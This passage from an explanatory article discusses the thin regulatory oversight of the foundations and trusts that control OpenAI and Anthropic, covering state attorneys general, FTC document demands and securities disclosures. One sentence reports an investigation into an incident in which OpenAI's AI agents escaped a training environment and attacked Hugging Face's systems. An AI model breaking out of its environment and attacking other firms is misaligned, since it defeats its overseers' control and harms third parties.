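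Unlike Denmark, the United States has no agency that supervises controlling foundations under a special law. Two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI, but they have many other charities to watch. One of them was investigating the company in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The same page reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Such inquiries examine a company's conduct rather than how well its overseer did its job.

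Anthropic's trust itself faces even less scrutiny. Shortly before the listing, loops noted that the trust's governing agreement was not public and that the trust did not have to publish any filings. The listing obliges Anthropic to tell investors about risks to their money, and Bracy and her coalition want the securities regulator to require the same of OpenAI. Investors can learn from these disclosures how the mission might reduce the share price, but no regulator's main job is to stop concern for the share price from weakening the mission.
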